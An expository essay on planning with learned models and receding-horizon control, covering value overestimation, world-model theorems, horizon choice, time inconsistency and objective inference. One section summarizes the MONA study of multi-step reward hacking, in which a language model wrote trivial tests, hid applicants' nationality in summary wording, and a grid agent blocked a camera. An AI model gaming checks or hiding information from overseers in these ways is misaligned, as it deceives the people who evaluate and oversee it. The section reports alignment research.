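Small prediction errors can build up over a plan, and this is the usual explanation for disappointing results from planning with learned models. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) argue that this buildup is only part of the problem.

Chang and colleagues start with a case in which the model and the value function are both perfect. An agent must choose the one right action out of ten at every step of a chain, and any other action leads to a dead end. A search that samples 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a good one if the sequences are three steps long. At ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million. This is a rather weak case against search in general, because an agent could avoid the failure by following the value function directly, as they acknowledge.

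Chang and colleagues' main experiment compares two learning agents of similar design. TD-MPC2 is a predictive controller that plans three steps ahead with a learned model and scores the end of each plan with a learned value function. MR.Q trains a similar model, but only to obtain a useful internal representation, and chooses its actions with a policy network. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then compared the versions on 17 simulated control tasks. The planner made MR.Q worse on 16 tasks and TD-MPC2 better on 12.

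Differences in the models' average accuracy don't explain this result. In one task, a one-legged robot has to stand upright, and the maximum score is 1,000. MR.Q's model had about an eighth of the prediction error of TD-MPC2's, yet the planner lowered MR.Q's score by 28 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 236. But Chang and colleagues measured these errors on states and actions from the trained agents' own runs. The planner also scores hundreds of other action sequences at each step, and a model that is accurate for an agent's usual behavior could be wrong about some of those. The comparison shows that average accuracy doesn't predict whether search will help, but model errors could still be part of the explanation.

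Chang and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the value function. When the planner controls the agent, the training data contain the planner's actions. But training the value function requires values for the actions the policy network would choose, because running the planner for every training example would be too slow. The data include few of those actions, so their estimated values are unreliable and often too high. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every task. The overestimates were smallest in the task with a four-legged "ant", the only one where the planner helped.

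The new agent, MRS.Q, counters this with deliberately pessimistic value estimates. It trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their ten estimates, both in training and when scoring plans. If each estimate were independently as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest would be too high in only 1 of 1,024 cases. The protection is weaker in practice because value functions trained on the same data share some of their errors, but using the lowest estimate still made a large difference. The table gives average scores on four sets of tasks, where higher is better.

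| Tasks | MR.Q without the planner | MR.Q with the planner | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

When Chang and colleagues used two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Using the average of the ten estimates instead of the lowest, but only when scoring plans, lowered the Gym score by 0.33. These tests support their explanation better than the accuracy comparison does, because they change only the value estimates. Pessimism also improved TD-MPC2 on all four sets, though by no more than 0.11.

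Search still doesn't always improve performance, and it can make training much slower. On the Control Suite, MR.Q without a planner did slightly better than MRS.Q, and a training run that took 10 hours with MR.Q took 53 with MRS.Q. All the tests used simulated bodies and three-step plans.

### Models that only have to support good decisions

An engineer can point to the model in MPC, but the word "model" is much less definite in learned systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. The closest match to a controller's model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, though the "state" may be a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to anything observable.

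MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, has a model of this kind. It searches with a model it has learned, whereas AlphaZero uses the true rules of the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts of the network. The first converts the present situation into internal numbers. The second predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward will follow. The third uses the numbers to estimate the situation's value and which actions are promising. Training compares the predicted rewards with real ones, and the value and action estimates with targets based partly on MuZero's own search. It never requires the internal numbers to reproduce the board or the screen.

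Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a certain set of policies, even if its other predictions are wrong. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a smoothness assumption, that minimizing a variant of MuZero's training loss also minimizes a measure of how far a model is from value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true dynamics remain.

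For the one-number plant, for example, the model −(2x + u) predicts every next state with the wrong sign. From 8, a move of −12 leads to 4, but this model predicts −4. The cost function squares the state, so 4 and −4 have the same cost, as do the best continuations from them. Every first move therefore gets the correct score, and the controller applies −1.5x, as it does with the true model.

The error shows up when the task changes. Suppose the target moves from 0 to 4, so that the stage cost is (x − 4)² + u². With the true model, the controller closes half the distance to 4 at each step. With the reversed model, it still applies −1.5x and brings the plant to 0. The reversed model's predictions were good enough for the original task, so testing the controller only on that task would not have revealed the error.

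He and colleagues looked for the same weakness in MuZero. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared each learned model's predicted rewards with the true rewards. The models were generally too inaccurate for judging policies, and they got worse as a policy moved away from the behavior that had produced the training data, which is where a search for new and better behavior needs accurate predictions.

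MuZero performs well anyway, partly because its search favors actions to which its policy network already assigns high probability. He et al. found that this steers the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate. The policy network therefore limits how far the search can exploit the model's errors, as pessimistic value estimates do in MRS.Q. It also limits how much the search can improve on the policy. He et al. suspect that the model's main contribution may be to represent policies and values more richly rather than to discover new plans.

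### Whether capable agents must contain a model

MuZero's designers gave it a component for a model, but many agents have no such component. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a certain sense, a capable enough agent cannot do without a model.

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal and acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

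Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, this limit is 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001.

The proof offers the agent bets on how often an action will succeed. In each bet, the agent must try the action a fixed number of times, and its first move commits it to getting either at most k successes or more than k. With ten tries and a success probability P of 0.7, an optimal agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 onward. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that P is near 0.7.

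Richens and colleagues also proved that no such result holds for agents that only pursue goals one step away, because such an agent can be optimal even when no one can infer the probabilities from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, as long as the agents performed well on average on long goals.

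A policy "contains" a model in this sense if it carries the information, even if it makes no predictions. The stored rule u = −1.5x makes none, but an observer who knew the cost function and the horizon, and knew that the rule was optimal for a plant of the form ax + u, could solve a(a² + 2)/(a² + 4) = 1.5 and find that a = 2. The same calculation on the rule u = −1.02x gives a = 1.5, the wrong factor in the controller's model. Richens and colleagues describe a similar variant of their theorem. If the observer assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, instead of succeeding in the real environment, the procedure recovers the agent's model, including its errors.

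Success at a single goal reveals much less. The reversed model −(2x + u) also leads to −1.5x, so an observer can't tell from that rule which way the plant moves. Distinguishing the two models would require a second target, such as 4. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an observer who starts with no knowledge of an environment with n states and m actions gains exactly n log m bits from learning the optimal policy for one reward function. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many.

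Several papers have since relaxed the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only that agents perform well on average over a set of tests, and proved that agents with a partial view need a memory that keeps track of what they can't see. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives only a partial model from competence on a fixed range of tasks.

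In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring competence at every goal. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and considers only the current state and its goal, any fixed guarantee on its success rate fails for some sufficiently deep goal. This undermines the idea that an observer could always get a more accurate model by setting deeper goals, though it doesn't contradict the original theorem, which concerns goals up to a chosen depth. Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of known dynamics but can't reveal unknown ones.

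None of these results settles whether an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show what the agent uses its model for. A table of optimal responses to every goal would satisfy the theorem without searching for anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an earlier theorem on causal models leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. To find out whether a network predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose, researchers have to examine its internal computation, as they have done with a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

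## The horizon: how far ahead the search looks

Every plan in the running example covers three steps, but the plant does not require that number. Changing the horizon changes the controller's rule, even if the model and the stage cost stay the same, and the controller fails altogether if the horizon is too short.

### The same plant with other horizons

The recursion from the first section gives the best rule for any horizon. After the first move of an N-step plan, N − 1 steps remain, so the controller applies −k·x, where k = 2P(N−1) / (1 + P(N−1)). The next state is then (2 − k)·x. For an unlimited horizon, P must satisfy P = 1 + 4P / (1 + P), which gives P = 2 + √5, or about 4.236.

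| Horizon N | P(N − 1) | Controller's rule | Change in the state at each step | Total cost from x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | × 2 | no limit |
| 2 | 1 | −x | × 1 | no limit |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5x | × 0.5 | 277.3 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.6x | × 0.4 | 271.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.615x | × 0.385 | 271.1 |
| unlimited | 4.236 | −1.618x | × 0.382 | 271.1 |

With a horizon of 1, the controller never acts, because its only move affects states that the cost doesn't include. With a horizon of 2, the best plan from 8 is −8 followed by 0. This plan keeps the state at 8 for the second step and would let it double to 16 afterwards, but the cost doesn't include that last state. The controller applies −8, measures 8 again and computes the same plan, so it adds 64 + 64 = 128 to the total cost at every step forever. After three steps the total is 384, already more than the roughly 271 that optimal control would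 accumulate over the entire run. Someone watching the plant might well conclude that the goal is to hold the state at 8.

Lengthening the horizon soon stops making much difference. Going from three steps to four lowers the total cost by about 2%, and going from four to five lowers it by less than 0.05%. From a horizon of two onward, each extra step brings k between five and seven times closer to its limit. Lü, Ma and Zuazua (2025) prove exponential convergence of this kind for plants with random disturbances in *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control*.

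Some problems are even less sensitive to the horizon length. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a simulated controller that weighs health against economic costs during a pandemic. Varying the horizon from 7 to 70 days changed the total cost by less than 0.15%, with the lowest cost at 35 days.

### What a terminal cost does

Without a terminal cost, the search ignores all costs after the horizon. Adding a terminal cost of 4.236x² to the last state removes this error. The recursion then starts at 4.236 and stays there, so every horizon gives the rule −1.618x. From a state of 8, a one-step search applies −12.94 and brings the plant to 3.06, as an unlimited search would.

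Smaller terminal weights act like a few extra steps of search. A one-step search with a weight of 1 applies the same rule as a two-step search with no terminal cost, and with a weight of 3 it matches a three-step search.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. With a weight w, a one-step search multiplies the state by 2 / (1 + w) at each step, so any weight above 1 brings the plant to its target. A very large weight forces the state almost to zero in one step, and the total cost approaches 320, or 18% above the minimum. With a weight below 1, the state grows without limit.

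A receding-horizon controller is optimal if its terminal cost is the exact value function. In *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018) prove that, for a class of nonlinear plants that start close enough to their target, the control error caused by an approximate terminal cost shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. A longer search can therefore make up for a less accurate terminal cost, and vice versa.

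Learned systems make the same trade-off. TD-MPC2 searches only three steps ahead because a learned value function scores the end of each plan. Chess programs also cut off their search and score the position reached, as Hutter notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006). A value that is too high corresponds to a terminal cost that is too low, so the running example suggests why inflated value estimates do so much damage.

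### When replanning keeps a plant stable

A controller is stable if it keeps the plant near its target after a small disturbance and eventually brings it back. A good plan at every step doesn't guarantee stability, because the controller discards most of each plan. Engineers have dealt with this problem in three main ways, which Kunisch and Pfeiffer list roughly in historical order.

The oldest is to require every plan to end at the target, or very close to it. If the plan ends exactly at the target, the controller can always follow the rest of its old plan at the next step and then stay there. That option has a lower cost than the old plan because it no longer includes the first step. The best new plan costs no more than that option, so the planned cost keeps falling. However, the requirement can be demanding. In the running example with a horizon of 1, it forces a move of −16 from a state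 of 8.

The next approach uses a control Lyapunov function as the terminal cost. From every state, some move must reduce this function by at least the stage cost of that step. In the running example, a terminal cost of w·x² meets this condition only when w is at least 4.236. The condition guarantees stability but is not necessary for it, since a one-step search stabilizes the system with any w above 1.

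Such functions are usually hard to design, and Grüne and Zanon look for simpler terminal costs. In their version of the plant, where the stage cost is u² alone, the controller never acts at any horizon. They show that adding a terminal cost of a·x² fixes this for any positive a if the horizon is long enough. With a = 0.1, for example, the state still grows at horizons of 1 and 2 but shrinks at 3.

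The third approach uses no terminal cost and relies on a long enough horizon. Pannek and Worthmann base their guarantee on the lowest score that any N-step plan can achieve from the present state, V(x). At every step along the plant's path, they require

V(present state) ≥ V(next state) + α · (stage cost of this step)

for some fixed α greater than 0 and at most 1. The total cost on the plant is then at most V(x)/α. In the running example with a horizon of 3, V falls from 256 to 64 in the first step, while the stage cost is 208. This gives α = 192/208, or about 0.92, and a limit of 277 on the total cost, which is what the controller actually pays. With a horizon of 2, V stays at 192, so α would have to be 0 and there is no guarantee.

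This test can also fail for a stable controller. For example, in Pannek and Worthmann's two-variable plant with a horizon of 3, some starting states violate the inequality. Comparing V every two steps instead of every step removes the violation.

Stability results without terminal costs still depend on the plant and the stage cost. Azmi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Receding Horizon Control with Sensor-Induced Positive Semidefinite State Penalization*, prove stability for stage costs that penalize only a few features of the state. Their conditions include that control can bring the plant to its target at limited cost, and that the state can't stay large without raising the cost, which is called detectability. The plant with a cost of u² alone isn't detectable, because its state can keep doubling forever at no cost.

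### Plans that the controller never carries out

From a state of 8, the three-step controller plans −4 as its second move but applies −6. The state x is then 4. The old plan has two steps left, so its move is −x, while the new search has three, so its move is −1.5x.

If the controller instead kept the same end point and searched over three steps, then two, then one, it would carry out its first plan exactly. It would also carry out that plan exactly if it used the exact terminal cost, and the second move would then be −4.94 both in the plan and on the plant.

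Decision theorists call an agent time-inconsistent if its later choices depart from its earlier plans even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this to bad planning, in which an agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, showed which ways of weighting future rewards avoid the problem in every environment. At any time, the agent's weights on the remaining steps must be proportional to the weights it gave those steps at the start. A fixed end date meets this condition, and so does geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant γ for each step of delay. A moving three-step window doesn't, because the fourth step has a weight of 0 now and 1 after the next move. Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that if weights depend only on the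 length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice.

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that adds up rewards over a two-step window waits at the first step for the 2/3, then waits at the second step for the 3/4. It never collects anything, even though at every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one. An agent with a geometric discount of 0.9 takes the 3/4 at the third step, as it planned from the beginning. Hutter used a similar example in 2006 to show that agents with a moving horizon can abandon their earlier plans.

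The two-step controller in the running example has a related problem. Every plan ends with a step of doing nothing, but the controller never reaches that step and keeps incurring a penalty of 128. With a horizon of 3 or more, departing from the plan helps in this plant. For example, carrying out the first three-step plan in full would have brought the state back to 8.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports on an agent that searched with a perfect model but kept postponing work toward a larger reward. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps to earn 1,000. Under one setting of hyperbolic discounting, which weights rewards inconsistently, it always planned to take the small reward now and then start working toward the large one. Over 200 steps it earned 792, whereas an agent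 that always worked toward the large reward earned 33,000. Geometric discounting produced no inconsistent actions, although agents that discounted heavily still chose the small reward.

Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious cases are rare among them, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that cutting off a consistent discount does little harm if the cut-off is deep enough. In control, the stage cost usually gives some protection too, because it penalizes large states at every step.

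Removing the limit on the horizon doesn't always help. Without discounting, an agent that lives forever can forever postpone a reward that grows as it waits. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, every k days of continuous work earn k² days of holiday. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days works for 10 and rests for 100. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before resting, and an immortal agent never stops working.

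Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows it is inconsistent and treats its later choices as those of other players in a game. With the two-step window, such an agent can wait at the first step and take 2/3 at the second. Waiting again would gain nothing, because it predicts that it would also wait at the third step, leaving no reward in its two-step window. The solution isn't unique, since taking 1/2 at the first step can also be part of a consistent set of predictions.

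### Model accuracy and planning depth

Time inconsistency can occur even with a perfect model. If a model contains errors, searching deeper can also make the resulting policy worse.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the planning horizon, which the designer can choose, from the evaluation horizon, which defines good performance. It expresses both as discount factors. The paper found that when an agent estimates its model from limited data, planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used for evaluation can produce a better policy.

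They explain this as a form of overfitting, in which a procedure fits chance patterns in its data. With a discount factor of 0, only immediate rewards matter, so the same policy is best whatever the model predicts. As the factor rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies eventually do. The more policies that could be optimal, the more likely it is that errors in the model determine which one appears best.

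Their bound on the loss from planning has two terms. With high probability, the loss is at most

R(g − γ) / ((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2nm|Π| / δ) / (2s) ).

Here γ is the planning discount, g the evaluation discount and R the largest possible reward. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent has s samples of each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term accounts for the loss from short-sightedness and disappears when γ = g. The second accounts for the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, so the best planning horizon lengthens with more data. Tests on 1,000 randomly generated environments confirmed this pattern.

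The direction of the error also matters in the one-number plant. The table gives the total cost starting from 8 when the plant's factor is 2 but the controller's model uses another number.

| Horizon | Model uses 1.5 | Model uses 2 | Model uses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | no limit | 277 |
| 3 | 3,298 | 277 | 671 |
| 4 | 955 | 271 | 1,000 |
| unlimited | 841 | 271 | 1,052 |

With a model that uses 3, the shortest horizon in the table works best because its weak moves offset the model's exaggeration. With a model that uses 1.5, a longer search helps because a short horizon and the model's error both make the controller too weak. Neither result involves overfitting, so a benefit from shallow planning isn't always evidence for Jiang and colleagues' explanation.

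Later work mostly supports the trade-off. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) derives performance bounds that favor longer horizons when the model is correct. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested horizons from 10 to 100 steps. With the largest prediction errors, a horizon of 20 did best, and the loss fluctuated and rose from 30 onward. A horizon of 10 was too short to control the plant well.

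The best depth can also vary within one task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and sets its planning horizon accordingly. The agent learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the theory to agents that observe only part of the state.

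But a model that predicts one step well can still be a poor basis for long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better at a short horizon, but at a longer one the two most accurate did worse than random actions because they overshot the target. They overshot possibly because a more accurate model leads the solver to choose near-maximal actions, which a cost on the final state alone doesn't penalize until the end. The three versions also differed in how much recent history they used, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

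### Four meanings of "horizon" in learned systems

In a simple predictive controller, N often determines both how far the search looks and how far ahead outcomes count. In a learned system, "horizon" can refer to at least four things, which needn't match. The last column of the table uses the one-step controller with a terminal weight of 4.236.

| Meaning | What it measures | One-step controller |
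|---|---|---|
| Depth of look-ahead | Steps that a search simulates before the system acts | 1 |
| Discount rate | How quickly later rewards lose weight | No discounting |
| Episode length | Steps in a training run before the environment resets | Not applicable |
| Reach of the objective | How far ahead outcomes still affect the system's choices | Unlimited |

The designer of a system such as TD-MPC2 sets how far ahead it looks. In a network without a built-in planner, researchers have to infer the depth, for instance from how extra thinking steps affect Sokoban networks. A policy network may choose actions that work well over the long term without simulating the future, as the stored rule −1.618x does.

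Discounting has no sharp cutoff, so researchers convert the discount factor γ into an effective horizon. Jiang and colleagues use 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95. Hutter uses the point beyond which half of the total weight remains, which is between 13 and 14 steps for the same γ. For any effective horizon, some task will need a longer one. For example, Hutter says an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

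Heavy discounting can also make planners with different objectives behave the same way. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner whose objective includes gaining information with one whose objective is reward alone. With γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a task that required repeated observations, because the discount removed most of the benefit of further observation. With γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 22 percentage points higher.

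Episode length limits which consequences can affect training, since a reward that would come after the reset never reaches the training algorithm. It doesn't limit how long the trained system's actions have effects, or how far ahead an objective inside the system might extend. Similarly, a discount factor is part of the training procedure, and the trained network doesn't have to contain anything corresponding to it.

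### Whether a short horizon makes a system safe

A system whose choices depend only on immediate outcomes has no reason to accept a loss now for a later gain. For example, it wouldn't behave well during testing just so that it could pursue something else afterwards. This makes short-sightedness, or myopia, attractive as a safety property.

In the running example, limiting the depth of search doesn't by itself produce myopia. A one-step controller with no terminal cost does nothing while the state doubles, but a one-step controller with a terminal weight of 4.236 acts as an unlimited search would. The second controller's far-sightedness comes entirely from its terminal cost, so anyone checking only the depth of search would miss it. Myopia can also be dangerous in an ordinary way, since a controller like the first would not account for a reactor overheating a minute later, beyond its horizon.

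Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply myopia to training instead. They focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions its designers didn't want, such as weakening a test first and passing it later. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for the later success it makes possible. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. This judgment works much like a terminal cost that people supply, since the agent gets credit for plans the overseer can recognize as good.

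Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model on two tasks, using the same two-step episodes and the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the second task, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each application from its summary. It learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the wording under ordinary training but not under MONA.

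A third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, but it could earn more reward by blocking a camera with one block and then pushing both in. With a one-step training horizon and good approval, the agent did what its designers intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without the hack at some horizons.

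The source of the approval mattered as much as the horizon. In one version of the loan task, the approval depended on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model finished the episode, and the copy's decision determined the score. Training still covered only one step, but the hack came back. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to that tone. The approval was acting as a terminal value, which brought the long-run incentive into the one-step optimization.

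MONA removes a training incentive but doesn't guarantee a myopic system, even when approval is based on human judgment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. A trained model might also have aims of its own that lead to multi-step hacks. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that hard-codes the answers a test expects, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about an action's future benefits. It can also lower performance, because an overseer won't approve a good plan that nobody understands. The paper's example is a 2016 AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant.

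## The objective: the written cost, the training goal and the goal behaviour suggests

In most of the examples so far, the stage cost stayed at x² + u² while changes to the model and the horizon altered the controller's behavior. Someone who sees only that behavior might misjudge what the controller minimizes. The engineer may also judge the running plant by a different standard from the one in the code.

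### Three objectives in one controller

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the base objective, which is the criterion by which training selects a system, and from the behavioral objective, which is what the system's behavior appears to optimize. More precisely, the behavioral objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, an ideal method for inferring a reward function from behavior, would recover.

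| Objective | In a trained network | In a predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | The criterion by which training selects the network | What the engineer wants from the running plant |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion the network's own search uses, if it has one | The cost in the code |
| Behavioral objective | The goal that the network's behavior suggests | The cost an observer would infer from the moves |

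A hand-written controller has no base optimizer, so the engineer's standard only stands in for a base objective. Suppose the engineer of the one-number plant wants the lowest sum of x² + u² over the plant's whole run. The code adds up the same formula over only three predicted steps. From a state of 8, the lowest achievable total is 271.1, and the three-step controller reaches 277.3.

Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. For the plant, outer alignment would fail if the sum of x² + u² were a poor measure of what its owner needs.

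### Where hard constraints belong

A constraint such as "no move larger than 10" does not appear in the written cost x² + u², but it affects which plan the controller chooses. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) includes constraints in the objective by assigning an infinite cost to any state or move that violates one. On this view, the mesa-objective of a constrained controller is the written cost plus these infinite penalties, so the weights alone do not fully specify it.

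A large enough finite penalty can have the same effect as an absolute limit. From a state of 8, the score of a first move u is 256 + 4(u + 12)², and the best unconstrained move is −12. If each unit beyond 10 adds 8 to the score, the best move becomes −11. If each unit adds 16 or more, the best move is exactly −10. Larger states need larger penalties to keep the move at −10.

A learning algorithm cannot calculate with infinite costs, so Gros and Zanon use finite penalties when they adjust a controller by reinforcement learning. They suggest that designers enforce safety-critical limits through robust planning methods instead.

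An observer may not notice a constraint, because near the target the three-step controller applies −1.5x with or without a limit of 10. Even an observer who sees that moves never exceed 10 can't tell whether the code contains a constraint or the valve can't open any further.

### What an observer would infer

Suppose an observer knows the plant's true rule, 2x + u, and sees every state and move. The observer assumes that the controller minimizes the sum of q·x² + u² over an unlimited horizon, and wants to find q. Multiplying a cost function by 10 would not change any decision, so the observer fixes the weight on u² at 1. The assumed cost also has no cross term (a multiple of x·u).

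For an optimizer of this kind, the lowest cost still to come is P·x², where P no longer changes from step to step. It must therefore satisfy

P = q + 4P / (1 + P),

and the best move is −2P·x / (1 + P). *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) gives the general formulas for plants with many state variables, which reduce to these for the one-number plant.

The real controller has a horizon of N and applies −2P(N−1)·x / (1 + P(N−1)). Comparing the two rules, the observer concludes that P equals P(N−1), and so that

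q = P(N−1) − 4P(N−1) / (1 + P(N−1)).

The recursion in the code, which uses a weight of 1, gives P(N) = 1 + 4P(N−1) / (1 + P(N−1)). Substituting this into the previous line leaves

q = 1 + P(N−1) − P(N).

| Horizon N | Controller's rule | P(N−1) | P(N) | Weight on x² in the code | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −x | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5x | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.6x | 4 | 4.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
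| 5 | −1.615x | 4.2 | 4.23 | 1 | 0.97 |

The inferred cost differs from the written one even though the model is perfect and the observer makes no measurement errors. At short horizons, P is still growing with every extra step, but the observer assumes that P has settled and attributes the controller's weak moves to a lower weight on x². As the horizon lengthens, the gap between P(N−1) and P(N) closes, and the inferred weight approaches 1.

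The zero at a horizon of 3 means that the controller appears to minimize only the size of its moves. Doing nothing would minimize a cost of u² alone, but the three-step controller does act. The observer can still explain its behavior by adding a requirement that the state must eventually reach zero. Halving the state at every step meets that requirement with the lowest total u².

The weight of −1 at a horizon of 2 makes even less sense as a goal. An optimizer with that cost would let the state double forever, because large states would lower its total cost. The equation has a solution, but no optimizer of the assumed kind behaves like the two-step controller, so the negative weight is a sign that the observer's assumption is wrong.

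The derivation comes from control theory, where it had a different purpose. In *Monotonicity and stabilizability properties of solutions of the Riccati difference equation*, Bitmead, Gevers and colleagues (1985) studied the Kalman filter, a procedure for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. They asked under what conditions an engineer could stop the filter's recursion at any step and keep using the latest values without losing stability. They treated each value in the recursion as the settled solution of a different problem, in which Q + P(i) − P(i+1) replaces the true weight Q. They note that the results apply equally to control.

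The technique became known as the "fake algebraic Riccati" method, a name Poubelle, Bitmead and Gevers (1988) used in *Fake algebraic Riccati techniques and stability*. De Nicolao and Bitmead (1997) applied it to predictive control in *Fake Riccati equations for stable receding-horizon control*. Magni and Sepulchre (1997) used a nonlinear version in *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality* to show that several receding-horizon schemes are optimal for some cost function and have the same stability margins as optimal control.

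These engineers used the altered cost to prove stability. The proof works when the fake weight is at least as large as the true one, which requires P to shrink from step to step. In the running example, P shrinks if the terminal weight is above 4.236. With a one-step horizon and a terminal weight of 10, the inferred weight on x² is 6.36, so the observer would overestimate how strongly the code penalizes large states.

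### How far behavior determines the cost

The inferred weight depends heavily on what the observer assumes. The next table shows the weight four observers would infer from the same rule, u = −1.5x, if each assumed a different horizon and no terminal cost.

| Horizon the observer assumes | Inferred weight on x² |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

All four explanations fit every move the controller makes, so more data from the same plant would not help the observers choose between them. Only the observer who knows the horizon recovers the weight in the code.

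If observers allow cross terms, they can easily find a cost that fits any rule. For example, the cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when the controller follows the rule u = −1.5x and positive otherwise. Gros and Zanon discuss costs of this form, which reproduce a given rule while making the cost of every future zero. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that a bottle cap's behavioral objective could be to do exactly what bottle caps do. Such an objective is always correct, but it doesn't help predict what the system would do if its circumstances changed.

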